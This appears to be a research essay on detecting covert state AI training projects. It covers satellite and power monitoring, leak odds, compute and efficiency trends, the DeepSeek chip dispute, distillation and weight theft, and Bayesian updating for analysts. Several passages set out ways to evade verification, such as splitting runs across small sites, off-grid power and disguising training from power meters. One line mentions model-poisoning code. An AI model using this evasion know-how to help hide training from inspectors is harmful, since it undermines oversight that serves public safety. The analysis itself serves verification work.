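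Private generation hides a cluster from the electricity company but adds visible equipment. In Memphis, local authorities offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, and in April 2025 a photographer in a small plane found 35. The Federation of American Scientists calls this a clear violation of the permits, and xAI began dismantling the extra turbines after residents complained. A government hiding a site would not allow such a flight, though it could not keep satellites from passing over.

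Construction gives the longest warning. According to the Federation, large data centres typically take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives just over a year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation. An analyst who spots a two-year project after six months has 18 months before the chips are running and another 100 days before the training run could finish. These timelines are for very large sites. Someone who converts an existing factory may need much less time and may leave no cleared land to photograph.

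Equipment orders can give warning even when construction does not. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends monitoring purchases of the equipment that data centres need, and Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' records. Transformers and chillers have to arrive before the chips can run, but how much warning their orders give depends on the manufacturers' backlogs. Since hospitals and factories also buy this equipment, an order is suspicious mainly when it is far too large for the building's stated purpose.

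### What the staff know

Large AI projects employ many people who could reveal them. Developers named 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, according to a count by Baker and colleagues. These lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres.

The chance of a leak rises quickly with the number of people who know about the project. Suppose each person has a 0.5% chance a year of telling a foreign government about it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person does so within a year is 78% with 300 people and 14% with 30. Real leaks are not independent, because the same security service watches everyone, but the comparison shows why a small team is much harder to catch. Argentina limited knowledge of its whole enrichment project to about a dozen people, and British analysts missed the plant.

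AI may make such small teams practical. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that the researchers who matter for frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for intelligence agencies to follow many of them. But Scher also expects AI systems to do a growing share of the research. Baker and colleagues think a project would still need people to lead it and run its buildings, even if software replaced its engineers.

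Money can persuade insiders to come forward. The US financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. However, those informants report to their own government under legal protection. An engineer who informed on a secret state laboratory would be committing treason, which is why Scher suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. It is unclear how much of the financial programme's success could be repeated under these conditions.

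### What open-source monitoring has achieved

Researchers without access to secret intelligence can now track a large part of the world's AI data centres. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that Epoch AI's public catalogue started with 13 of the largest American sites, which held an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered by November 2025. By September 2026 the catalogue covered 86 sites and about 44% of the total. The latest estimate, for 3 December 2026, is 46%, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%.

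Epoch would not necessarily have a 46% chance of finding a hidden cluster, because a covert site would be missing from most of the sources it relies on. Epoch learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, then uses satellite images and building permits to work out their size. It has found some data centres by accident while studying others nearby, and has searched a county by eye when it knew roughly where to look. Searching a whole country for a building that nobody has mentioned is much harder, and the Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite photographs poorly suited to it.

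Once analysts know where a site is, they can measure it fairly well. Epoch counts the cooling units and the fans on them, then calculates how much power the computers inside can use. It thinks 80% of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for a 38 MW site would mean between 27 and 53 MW. Mistakes can be much larger if analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and first estimated 1,500 MW, which it realised was unrealistic for a building of that size.

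Images can also show that an owner's claims are wrong. Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures at its new Ajman site were complete. The Federation's analysis found that the foundations were still unfinished in early April and that the steel, if correctly identified, was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had also promised to have the site operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved the first phase to December 2026. An analyst tracking a state's declared sites could check its promises in the same way.

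All of this work concentrates on sites larger than the 38 MW cluster a covert actor would need for 10^26 FLOP. The Federation's study covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and Epoch warns that its search could miss many data centres below 100 MW, which together could hold a significant amount of computing power.

Clusters in China are even harder to spot. Epoch's catalogue consists mostly of American sites, although it accepts smaller ones abroad to improve its geographical balance, and its methodology gives a coverage estimate for the world but not for China. Building permits, one of its most reliable sources, vary in availability by country. Epoch tells data centres from warehouses by their outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and substations, but Chinese substations are often indoors.

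Epoch used satellite images, company disclosures and the chips Huawei had available to estimate the Horinger site's present size and its growth to 141,000 H100e by early 2028. The site has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, so Epoch can evidently study Chinese sites much smaller than the world's largest. But Huawei was not hiding Horinger. The site's 81,000 H100e would also be only about 4% of the roughly 2 million that China had at the end of 2025, so studying this one site reveals little about where the rest are.

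### What a state can do alone

The verification papers propose many ways to find undeclared clusters, some of which require the suspected state to cooperate. Wasil and colleagues distinguish between methods that a government can use alone, methods that require access, and methods that require changes to the chips.

| Method | Whose cooperation it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Nobody's | Analysts have tracked known sites and run one small classifier test |
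| Customs and financial records | Other governments and banks | They have exposed smuggling, but rarely located clusters |
| Spies and intercepted messages | Nobody's | Mixed record on secret weapons programmes |
| Aircraft | Whoever controls the airspace | Revealed the extra turbines in Memphis |
| Electricity records | The utility's, unless spies obtain them | Proposed for AI |
| Vibration and sound sensors | Access to the surroundings | Proposed; can confirm a suspicion but not search a country |
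| Interviews and short-notice inspections | The suspected state's | Precedents in arms control; proposed for AI |
| Chips that refuse forbidden work | Chipmakers' and owners' | Developers have yet to make them secure enough |

Intercepting messages may be of limited use. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the heavy traffic of a training run stays within the cluster, and only modest, intermittent traffic passes over the internet. People's plans and purchases are probably better targets for intelligence. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own work.

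The papers differ on how much to trust satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites make sites of 10,000 H100e mostly detectable, but only if the owner is not trying to hide them. If the owner is, they cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100e, though they expect the largest to be difficult to conceal. Baker and colleagues design their scheme for determined violators, so they rely mainly on chip tracking, secure hardware, informants, interviews and spies. They keep satellites as a supplement because trying to avoid satellites may involve more contractors and other people who could reveal the project.

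An agreement would give inspectors rights that no outsider has. They could visit suspicious buildings, check declared data centres for secret rooms, and watch chip warehouses to make sure nobody was running the chips inside. The draft treaty that expects inspectors to locate large data centres within days or weeks assumes such access. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a legal precedent, since it lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state. According to Scher, no state has ever used that right, so it offers little evidence about how often such inspections would find anything.

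Most of the technology is also unfinished. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years with a serious effort. But one scheme it describes requires them to install special hardware in data centres and build another data centre that they all trust. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counts barely 50 people working on technical AI verification worldwide. It wants American agencies to prepare to find foreign clusters with satellites, infrared sensors, spies and supply-chain data, because monitoring declared data centres is of little use if a rival has large undeclared ones.

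Realistic tests would help show whether hidden clusters can be found. The Institute for Progress proposes a competition in which teams get small clusters, sign mock agreements, and win prizes for cheating undetected or proving that someone else cheated. This would mostly test how well inspectors can monitor clusters they already know about. To test searching, the competition would need sites that the searchers had not been told about and that the owners had tried to make look ordinary. The published results for Epoch's catalogue, the Federation's case studies and Clymer's classifier all concern data centres that nobody is known to have disguised.

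### Spreading a run over many sites

A developer can split a training run among several data centres. This slows training somewhat, but it weakens every sign that depends on a site's size. Six sites could share 29,000 H100s, with fewer than 5,000 at each site drawing about 6 MW. Thirty sites would draw about 1.3 MW each. The total would still be at least 38 MW.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects violators of a ban on large training runs to work this way, which is one reason it recommends tracking chips. Scher suggests an agreement might even prohibit research on decentralised training, because better methods would make the agreement harder to verify.

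More sites also give inspectors more chances to find one. If they have an independent 10% chance of finding each of six small sites, they have a 47% chance of finding at least one. Finding one would be a limited success, since it would hold only a sixth of the chips and may look like an ordinary business. But it could expose the others if it led inspectors to a shared supplier, manager or network. Baker and colleagues therefore expect informants and chip tracking to remain useful when searches for large buildings fail.

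Early research needs so little computing power that a search would probably not find it. Scher cites an analysis which found that about half of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had taken fewer than eight H100e to develop. He considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. A covert project could therefore do much of its preparation before it had a building large enough to identify in photographs. However, ideas that work in small experiments often fail at scale, and testing them at scale takes more chips.

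### Whether rivals can rely on seeing each other

Some theories of deterrence depend on rivals being able to see each other's AI projects. The best known, mutual assured AI malfunction, holds that no state will race for a decisive lead if it expects others to sabotage the attempt by hacking the project or attacking its data centres. The threat can work only if the other states notice the project in time. Critics reply that states are likely to miss real projects and to see threatening ones where none exist.

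The theory is better supported for the largest open projects. A cluster that matches the frontier already needs around 190 MW by the H100 calculation, and that requirement is growing about threefold a year. Satellites can track the construction of such a site for a year or more, but they cannot show what runs inside it. Even after studying a data centre in detail, Epoch sometimes does not know which company uses it, or how much of it. A rival might watch a commercial campus grow for two years without learning that the government had taken it over for a secret training run.

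Missed projects are the bigger problem at 10^26 FLOP, where a cluster may be no larger than an ordinary data centre. Searching buildings of that size also produces more false alarms. Suppose a country has 200 data centres above 10 MW and one of them houses a covert project. A monitoring system that flags 90% of covert sites and 5% of innocent ones would be impressive by present standards, but it would flag about ten innocent sites. Each flagged site would have only about an 8% chance of being the covert one.

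Monitoring that is good enough to deter a government from hiding a project may be far too weak to justify sabotaging one. Even a 30% chance of discovery might deter the government, since it could lose chips that it can't replace and provoke a war. But a rival considering an attack needs to be nearly sure that a particular building houses the project, or it may bomb a commercial data centre. A government that knows this has less reason to fear sabotage.

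## Whether training compute still marks the frontier

Governments mostly want to know when a covert actor will have a model as capable as the world's best. A forecast of when the actor will finish a training run of a given size answers that question only if the best models come from the largest runs. OpenAI's GPT series used to fit this pattern, with each generation using about 100 times more training compute than the last. But OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). An actor can also get a strong model by copying someone else's.

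### How quickly a hidden stock falls behind

The 500,000 hidden H100e in the AI Futures Project's scenario could do about 1.7×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, more than three times Epoch's estimate of 5×10^26 for Grok 4. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level in mid-2025, they passed 1.7×10^27 FLOP in spring 2026. At that rate, they would reach about 6×10^28 FLOP by mid-2028, about 36 times what the hidden chips could do in 100 days.

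The fivefold rate comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), which measures growth since 2020. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The table shows what that interval and two slower rates would mean for the same 500,000 H100e.

| Growth of the largest runs | When the stock matches them | How many times too small by mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 6× a year | March 2026 | 63 |
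| 5× a year | April 2026 | 36 |
| 4× a year | May 2026 | 19 |
| 2.5× a year | November 2026 | 4.5 |
| 1.7× a year | Late 2027 | 1.4 |

The matching date barely changes within Epoch's interval, but the later shortfall more than triples. At the two slower rates, a hidden stock that never grew would stay close to the frontier for years.

There are good reasons to expect slower growth. The length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects this to stop around 2027, when runs reach nine months and extending them further is no longer worthwhile. Fivefold annual growth in training compute would then fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster. Leading developers have also been taking a larger share of the world's computing power, so theirs has grown faster than the total. Epoch AI thinks their share could stop growing within a few years, which would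 tie their growth more closely to chip production. The computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate in the fourth row.

### The largest runs and the best models

Epoch AI's trend of fivefold annual growth describes the models trained with the most compute, which are often not the best ones. Epoch found that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. At fivefold a year, the largest runs would have grown about 56-fold in that time. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used well over three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat its rivals.

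GPT-4.5 was a similar disappointment. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the GPT trend, but OpenAI used less than it had for GPT-4.5.

Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI had found a better use for its compute. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and in post-training the developer improves it on chosen tasks. Developers used to use about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. From late 2024, new methods for training models to reason made post-training much more productive, and Epoch estimates that they let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold for the same performance. In its illustration, a developer who spends $20 million on pre-training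 and $2 million on post-training gets the performance that previously took $200 million and $2 million. The tenfold figure is rough because it comes from limited data and depends on the benchmark.

OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time and the compute for experiments to do so while competitors were taking its customers. A covert project without customers would face less of this pressure, though it might be racing a rival government.

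Epoch predicted that this detour would be temporary, because post-training compute could not keep multiplying without becoming a large share of the total. It correctly forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

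### What is known about the 2026 models

OpenAI gave no FLOP figure for Astra, but the number of chips and the training time allow a rough estimate. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that the 100,000 GPUs were from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says training took 90 to 120 days but gives no source for this. If each GPU counts as 2.5 H100e and utilisation was 40%, the run used between 8×10^26 and 10^27 FLOP.

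That is only about twice Grok 4's training compute. Growth of fivefold a year would have put the largest run at about 3.3×10^27 FLOP by September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. If no other developer did a bigger run, the largest runs grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9 a year over this period. The table's last row is based on this range.

The estimate does not rule out the fivefold trend. With 60% utilisation, 8-bit arithmetic and 120 days, the same chips could have done 3.1×10^27 FLOP. OpenAI also said that other models played a significant role in supervising the training, and it is unclear whether the 100,000 GPUs include those used to run these models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expects the next run to use 400,000 GPUs but gave no date. With Astra's chips and 40% utilisation, such a run would do about 3.5×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, roughly what the trend implied for September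 2026.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user backslashN (2026) reports that Anthropic said its frontier models mostly took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, including post-training, and in many cases considerably less. Another user replied that the statement concerned most of the Claude models released in 2026, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". The largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could therefore have used more.

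If this second-hand account is right, some of the year's leading models used about a thirtieth of the compute that the fivefold trend gives for September 2026, and did not exceed California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The account also casts doubt on outside estimates, such as Epoch AI's speculative 2025 figure of 1.5×10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4. Either that model used more compute than most of its successors or the estimate was too high.

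The statement raises concern because most proposed international agreements rely on monitoring large amounts of compute. The cluster needed for 10^26 FLOP, about 29,000 H100s, could be mistaken for an ordinary data centre.

But 29,000 chips would not necessarily be enough for a covert actor to produce a leading model, because developers also need compute for experiments before the final run. Epoch AI cites media reports indicating that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments. OpenAI's spending on research compute, including final runs, was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. An actor that already knows which methods work can skip many of these experiments, but one that has to discover the methods itself needs many chips even if its final run is small. An independent developer's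 total number of chips may therefore be a better guide to what it can achieve than the size of its largest run.

### The same capability for less compute

Developers can train a better model with the same amount of compute each year because they find better algorithms and training data. These gains help small actors. Epoch AI has estimated that algorithmic and architectural improvements are equivalent to a threefold increase in compute each year, as cited in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. Other published estimates include about sixfold and a range of 16-fold to 60-fold.

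These estimates differ partly because they include different sources of progress. CSIS counts better training data separately, so the threefold figure excludes it. An estimate based on comparing whole models that reach the same score also includes the effects of better data, better post-training and anything the later model learned from a stronger model's outputs.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the period chosen. Suppose ordinary progress is threefold a year and the reasoning methods added a single tenfold gain. An analyst who measured only the year of that gain would find 30-fold progress. Over two years she would find about 9.5-fold a year, and over five years about 4.8-fold. A high rate measured around 2025 may therefore not last.

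The highest estimates also describe developers catching up to a capability that another developer reached first. The first developer has to find out what works, while later ones can copy the approach and leave out whatever proved unnecessary. A covert actor that follows published research is also catching up, so the higher rates may describe its progress better, provided it can get the same methods and data.

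The next table shows how long after mid-2025 each of three small clusters could match Grok 4's result in a 100-day run at 40% utilisation. The smallest has as many chips as the Chinese appliance maker bought, and Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster the size of the middle one.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | 2,400 H100s | 5,000 H100s | 29,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
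| 3× | 3.7 years | 3.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 6× | 2.3 years | 1.9 years | 11 months |
| 16× | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 7 months |
| 60× | 1.0 year | 10 months | 5 months |

If efficiency improves threefold a year, the 5,000 chips reach Grok 4's level in mid-2028. If it improves 60-fold a year, they could have reached it in spring 2026. This gap of more than two years is as large as the uncertainty from the AI Futures Project's full range of estimates for the number of hidden chips, assuming the stock triples every year. For small clusters and past capabilities, a forecaster would learn at least as much from a better estimate of efficiency as from a better chip count.

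Efficiency does less for an actor trying to match the current frontier, because the leaders use the better methods too. In mid-2028 the 500,000 H100e would still be 36 times short of the largest run, whatever the rate of algorithmic progress. What changes is how far behind that leaves the actor in time. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and efficiency improves by a factor a, the leaders' effective compute grows by 5 × a each year, so

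lag = ln 36 / ln (5 × a) years

With no algorithmic progress, the lag would be 2.2 years. It would be about 16 months with threefold progress, 13 months with sixfold and under 8 months with 60-fold. A covert project with a thirty-sixth of the leaders' compute might be only about a year behind them if it learned of every improvement immediately and the improvements worked equally well at its smaller scale. But a secret project may not hear of methods that companies keep to themselves, and some ideas may pay off only in very large runs.

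Whether a one-year lag is reassuring depends on what the actor would use the model for. A government that fears a particular capability, such as finding serious flaws in software, cares about when the actor will reach that level. Whether the actor will still be a year behind the frontier at that point matters more if the government fears a decisive military or economic advantage.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

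When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, it gave outsiders an unplanned test of whether they could judge a developer's hardware from its models. A week later, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app on Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of market value in a day. Many commentators took R1 to mean that a good model no longer needed huge numbers of advanced chips.

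DeepSeek said in its paper on V3, the model underlying R1, that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $5.576 million. It would occupy about 1,160 chips for 100 days. If an H800 is as fast as an H100 and utilisation was 40%, the run used about 4×10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU's threshold.

Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first American export controls, and Chinese companies could legally buy it until October 2023. A count of smuggled chips would have missed a training run on legally bought H800s. According to reporting cited by CSIS, there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling then because the legal chips were good enough.

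CSIS rejects some commentators' claim that the results were propaganda, because American university researchers had already reproduced some of the results. It describes DeepSeek's models as broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024, and considers their low cost unsurprising because the cost of reaching a given level of performance had been falling for years. Analysts were surprised instead that a Chinese company had made the advances.

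The chips were harder to check. DeepSeek had a reason to hide any H100s, because admitting to them would have meant admitting it broke American law. The industry analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that many of its engineering choices made sense mainly for chips with slow connections, like the H800. This is good evidence that DeepSeek used H800s, but it doesn't rule out other chips. Some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek had trained R1 on H100s.

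The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, wrote that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. It listed at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, plus 10,000 older A100s, and estimated that they had spent $1.63 billion on servers. The A100 count, at least, was plausible, because the Financial Times had reported that High-Flyer owned more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022.

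The $5.6 million and $1.63 billion figures are compatible because the first is a hypothetical rental cost for one final training run, while the second is the price of everything the two companies were thought to own. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued at the time that the cost of the final run is a poor guide to a project's actual cost.

Converting the chips to H100e narrows the gap between the claims further. An H20 trains at about 15% of an H100's speed, so the 50,000 chips amount to about 24,500 H100e. In 100 days they could do about 8.5×10^25 FLOP, roughly 20 times the compute of V3's run. An analyst would therefore have greatly underestimated DeepSeek's stock by inferring it from the V3 paper, or greatly overestimated V3's run by inferring it from the stock.

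The dispute has apparently never been settled in public, for these models or for V4, the series that followed. US officials think some smuggled chips went to DeepSeek, but that is one side's claim. Outsiders had much more success checking the methods, because DeepSeek published papers that other researchers could test, which a covert project would not do.

### What a released model can reveal

Anyone can test a released model, so its quality is the easiest evidence to collect about a developer's progress. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) put Chinese models about half a year behind the leading American ones.

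The lag is similar for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that these models had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026 on Epoch's index of capabilities. The average gap was eight points. At the index's usual pace of 14 points a year, that would be about seven months of progress, so the four-month figure may slightly understate the lag. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, where the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

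A covert actor can therefore get within about half a year of the frontier by downloading an open model and running it on its own chips. A secret training run would close the remaining gap and add capabilities that open developers leave out or try to suppress. This would change if the leading open developers stopped publishing their models' parameters.

If a Chinese company releases a model that matches the best American one of three months earlier, it may have done a large training run on chips nobody knew about. It may also have used better methods, rented chips in Malaysia or started from another company's open model. At the published rates of progress, methods six months newer would cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of between 1.7 and nearly 8. An analyst who did not know how recent the company's methods were could easily mistake better methods for several times more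 chips.

Another possibility is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model can do well with much less compute than it would otherwise need, because another company has already trained the stronger model. Lohn told the commission that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused Chinese developers of distillation, but he did not estimate how much the Chinese models gained from it. He also said that leaked Anthropic code included a routine for poisoning models trained to copy the company's product.

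Distillation makes the size of a training run harder to interpret, even when the figure is public. Epoch AI asks whether the training compute of a small model should include that of the larger model that generated its data. A regulator tracking how much compute the world devotes to AI has a case for including it. Someone estimating what a covert actor could do with its own chips should exclude it, because the actor didn't need the chips that trained the larger model. The actor does need access to that model, though, and the company providing it may notice an unusual volume of requests, which could expose a project that nobody had found by looking for its data centre.

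A thief who steals a model's weights (its trained parameters) needs no training run. Lohn thinks China's motives for such theft have been growing. The leading models now give attackers an advantage in cyber operations. When he testified in April 2026, Anthropic was not letting the public test its Mythos model, so he argued that China would have to steal Mythos to learn what it could do. But he described no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights, and he called China's incentives mixed because its government also wants to avoid depending on American technology.

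Theft can matter more to the forecast than training does. Suppose a forecaster gives a state a 5% chance of secretly training a frontier model by the end of 2028 and a 15% chance of stealing one by then. If the two are independent, the chance that it gets a frontier model is about 19%, nearly four times the chance from training alone. The state would still need chips to run the model, but it could start with a few and add more later. Without the chips and skills to improve a stolen model, the state would fall behind again within months unless it could repeat the theft.

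### Actors that release nothing

All of these lags compare models that someone has released or at least allowed others to test, so they exclude any model a ministry trains for its own use. If the best public Chinese model is six months behind, a secret one could be further behind, level or ahead without changing the measured lag.

A country's best public model may not be the most capable one it has. The argument that a company would sell any better model it had is weaker for Chinese companies if Lohn is right that they compete mainly to spread cheap, good-enough models rather than to have the most capable one. The argument does not apply to a government laboratory.

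Using a secret model might still reveal it, for example through a wave of unusually capable cyberattacks. So far this kind of evidence has depended on the attacker using someone else's model. Lohn described a Chinese operation that linked about twenty AI models to attack real targets with ordinary tools. Outsiders know how it worked because the attacker used Anthropic's models. If the attacker had run its own models, Anthropic would have had nothing to report, and the victims would have seen only the ordinary tools.

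## How new evidence should move the forecast

A forecaster will rarely get proof that a covert AI project exists. She is more likely to see an odd equipment order, a gap in customs records or a year in which monitoring finds nothing. If she can judge how likely each observation would be with and without a covert project, she can use Bayes' theorem, a standard rule of probability, to calculate how far it should move her estimate.

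### Odds before and after

The theorem is easiest to use with odds. A 20% chance that a project exists means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, because the chance that there is none is four times as large. These are the prior odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if a covert project exists than if none does. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which serve as the prior odds for the next piece of evidence:

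posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, which describes CIA research he took part in, gives the example of foreign troops moving to a border. If troops are twice as likely to do this before a war as otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 2, and seeing them move doubles the odds of war. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

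As an example with invented numbers, suppose an analyst starts with a 20% chance that a state has a covert project. She thinks her government's monitoring would have a 60% chance of finding such a project within a year. A year passes and it finds nothing. The chance of finding nothing was 40% if the project exists and 100% if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.4. Her odds fall from 0.25 to 0.1, a probability of about 9%. She then learns of an unusual order for electrical equipment, which she judges five times as likely if the project exists as if it doesn't. Her odds rise to 0.5, a probability of about 33%.

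Her answer depends heavily on the 60%. The table repeats the calculation for other detection probabilities.

| Chance of finding the project in a year | After a year of silence | After the equipment order |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 56% |
| 20% | 17% | 50% |
| 60% | 9% | 33% |
| 90% | 2% | 11% |

If the true detection probability was 20%, the lack of a detection should hardly have reassured her, and after the order she should put the probability of a project at 50%. Two analysts could agree about the state and the order but reach estimates of 11% and 50% because they disagree about how good the monitoring is.

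### What a year of silence is worth

Nobody has published a detection probability for clusters that a state is trying to hide, and Epoch AI's coverage of mostly announced sites is no substitute. If an analyst can only put the chance that monitoring would find a project between 0 and 90%, finding no project leaves the probability that one exists between 2 and 20%.

Researchers can measure some detection rates. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether a power meter could reveal a training run hidden in a data centre whose operator claimed it was only running finished models. With the best disguise the researchers found, about one training run in seven was still undetected after a day. If false alarms are rare, a clean reading after a day has a likelihood ratio of about 0.14 even against that disguise, which would lower a 20% probability of hidden training to about 3%.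 The reading is evidence only about the declared building with the meter, not about buildings that inspectors don't know about.

To estimate how often searchers find hidden buildings, a government could set up disguised test sites and count how many its own searchers find. Ten sites would be too few. If the searchers found six, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from 26 to 88%, and after a year without a detection the analyst's forecast could be anywhere from 3 to 16%. Finding sixty out of a hundred would narrow the forecast to between 7 and 11%, provided that a rival's disguises are no better than those in the test.

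Repeated silence is also weaker evidence than it seems. If monitoring had an independent 60% chance of success each year, five silent years would reduce the 20% probability to about 0.3%. If the analyst instead thinks the annual chance is equally likely to be 60% or 20%, the probability after five silent years falls only to about 4%, because the silence is also evidence that the monitoring is poor. And if whatever hid the project in the first year hides it every year, the probability stays at 9% however long she waits.

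Similar reasoning applies to using several methods at once. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" ways to verify an agreement. Three of them depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear. If each had a 30% chance of exposing a project and the chances were independent, silence from all three would lower a 20% probability of a covert project to about 8%. But a security service that keeps its staff from talking to one audience will probably keep them from talking to the others. If the three always succeed or fail together, the probability falls only to 15%.

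Electricity records have a similar weakness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that some naval reactors produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might be able to power a large cluster without its public grid. Normal grid records are therefore some evidence against a covert cluster that uses the grid, but little evidence against one with its own power source.

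Finding no sign of a project also becomes less informative later. Zlotnick warns that evidence about a government's current policy loses value over time because governments make new decisions. Monitoring that found nothing in 2026 could not have found a project that began in 2027. If the analyst puts the probability that a state has a project at 9%, and thinks a state without one has a 5% chance of starting one in the next year, her estimate a year later should be nearly 14% unless she has kept looking.

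### Whether, how large and how soon

The equipment order in the example changed only the estimated chance that a project exists. The analyst also needs to estimate the chance that an existing project would finish a run of a given size by a given date. Suppose she puts the chance of existence at 33% and gives an existing project an even chance of finishing a 10^26 FLOP run by the end of 2029. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a forecast of about 17% for that date.

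An engineer's report that a ministry has a secret training programme is evidence that the programme exists. If such a report is three times as likely when the programme is real as when it isn't, the probability that the programme exists should rise from 33% to 60%. The engineer may know nothing about the number of chips, in which case the probability that the programme reaches frontier scale if it exists should stay at 50%, and the overall forecast should rise from 17% to 30%.

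Suppose infrared images suggest that a suspected building uses about 6.5 megawatts, which is evidence of the cluster's size. That is enough power for 5,000 H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each. At 40% utilisation, they would need about 580 days to do 10^26 FLOP and 58 days to do 10^25. The analyst should lower the probability of the larger run by 2029 and leave that of the smaller one almost unchanged. She has no reason to change the 33%, because the cluster's small size doesn't make it less likely to exist.

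When a transformer maker announces that deliveries to the site will be a year late, the analyst changes only her estimate of when the project will finish. If she had given it a 30% chance of finishing by the end of 2028, she now gives it roughly a 30% chance of finishing by the end of 2029, and the forecast falls from 17% to 10%.

Some observations, such as a year with no discovery, should change several parts of the forecast at once. Suppose a covert project is equally likely to be large, with a 90% chance of discovery in a year, or small, with a 30% chance. The average chance of discovery is 60%, so a year without one lowers the probability that a project exists from 20% to 9%, as before. But if a project does exist, the chance that it is small has risen from 50% to nearly 88%. An analyst who updated only the probability that a project exists would overestimate the chance of a large one,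 which her monitoring had nearly ruled out.

### Evidence that is weaker than it looks

Suppose a newspaper and a think tank both report the suspicious order from the same customs record. Given that the record exists, the think tank is about as likely to write about it whether or not there is a covert project, so its report has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Counting both reports at five to one would raise the forecast from 9% to 71% instead of 33%.

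The same mistake with weaker evidence is harder to notice. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes CIA reports from the 1970s in which analysts scored the evidence for a coming war, item by item. In his example, an Israeli minister says that the economy is in a state of war and scarcity. An analyst thinks the minister would say this 99% of the time if Israel were planning an attack and 80% of the time if it were not, which raises the probability of an attack only from 10% to 12%. Treating ten such remarks as independent would raise it from 10% to 48%, even if all ten ministers were repeating one government slogan.

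The Institute for Progress wants US agencies to give analysts of Chinese technology access to all the raw intercepts and agents' reports on the subject. One advantage is that the analysts could see when two reports come from the same source.

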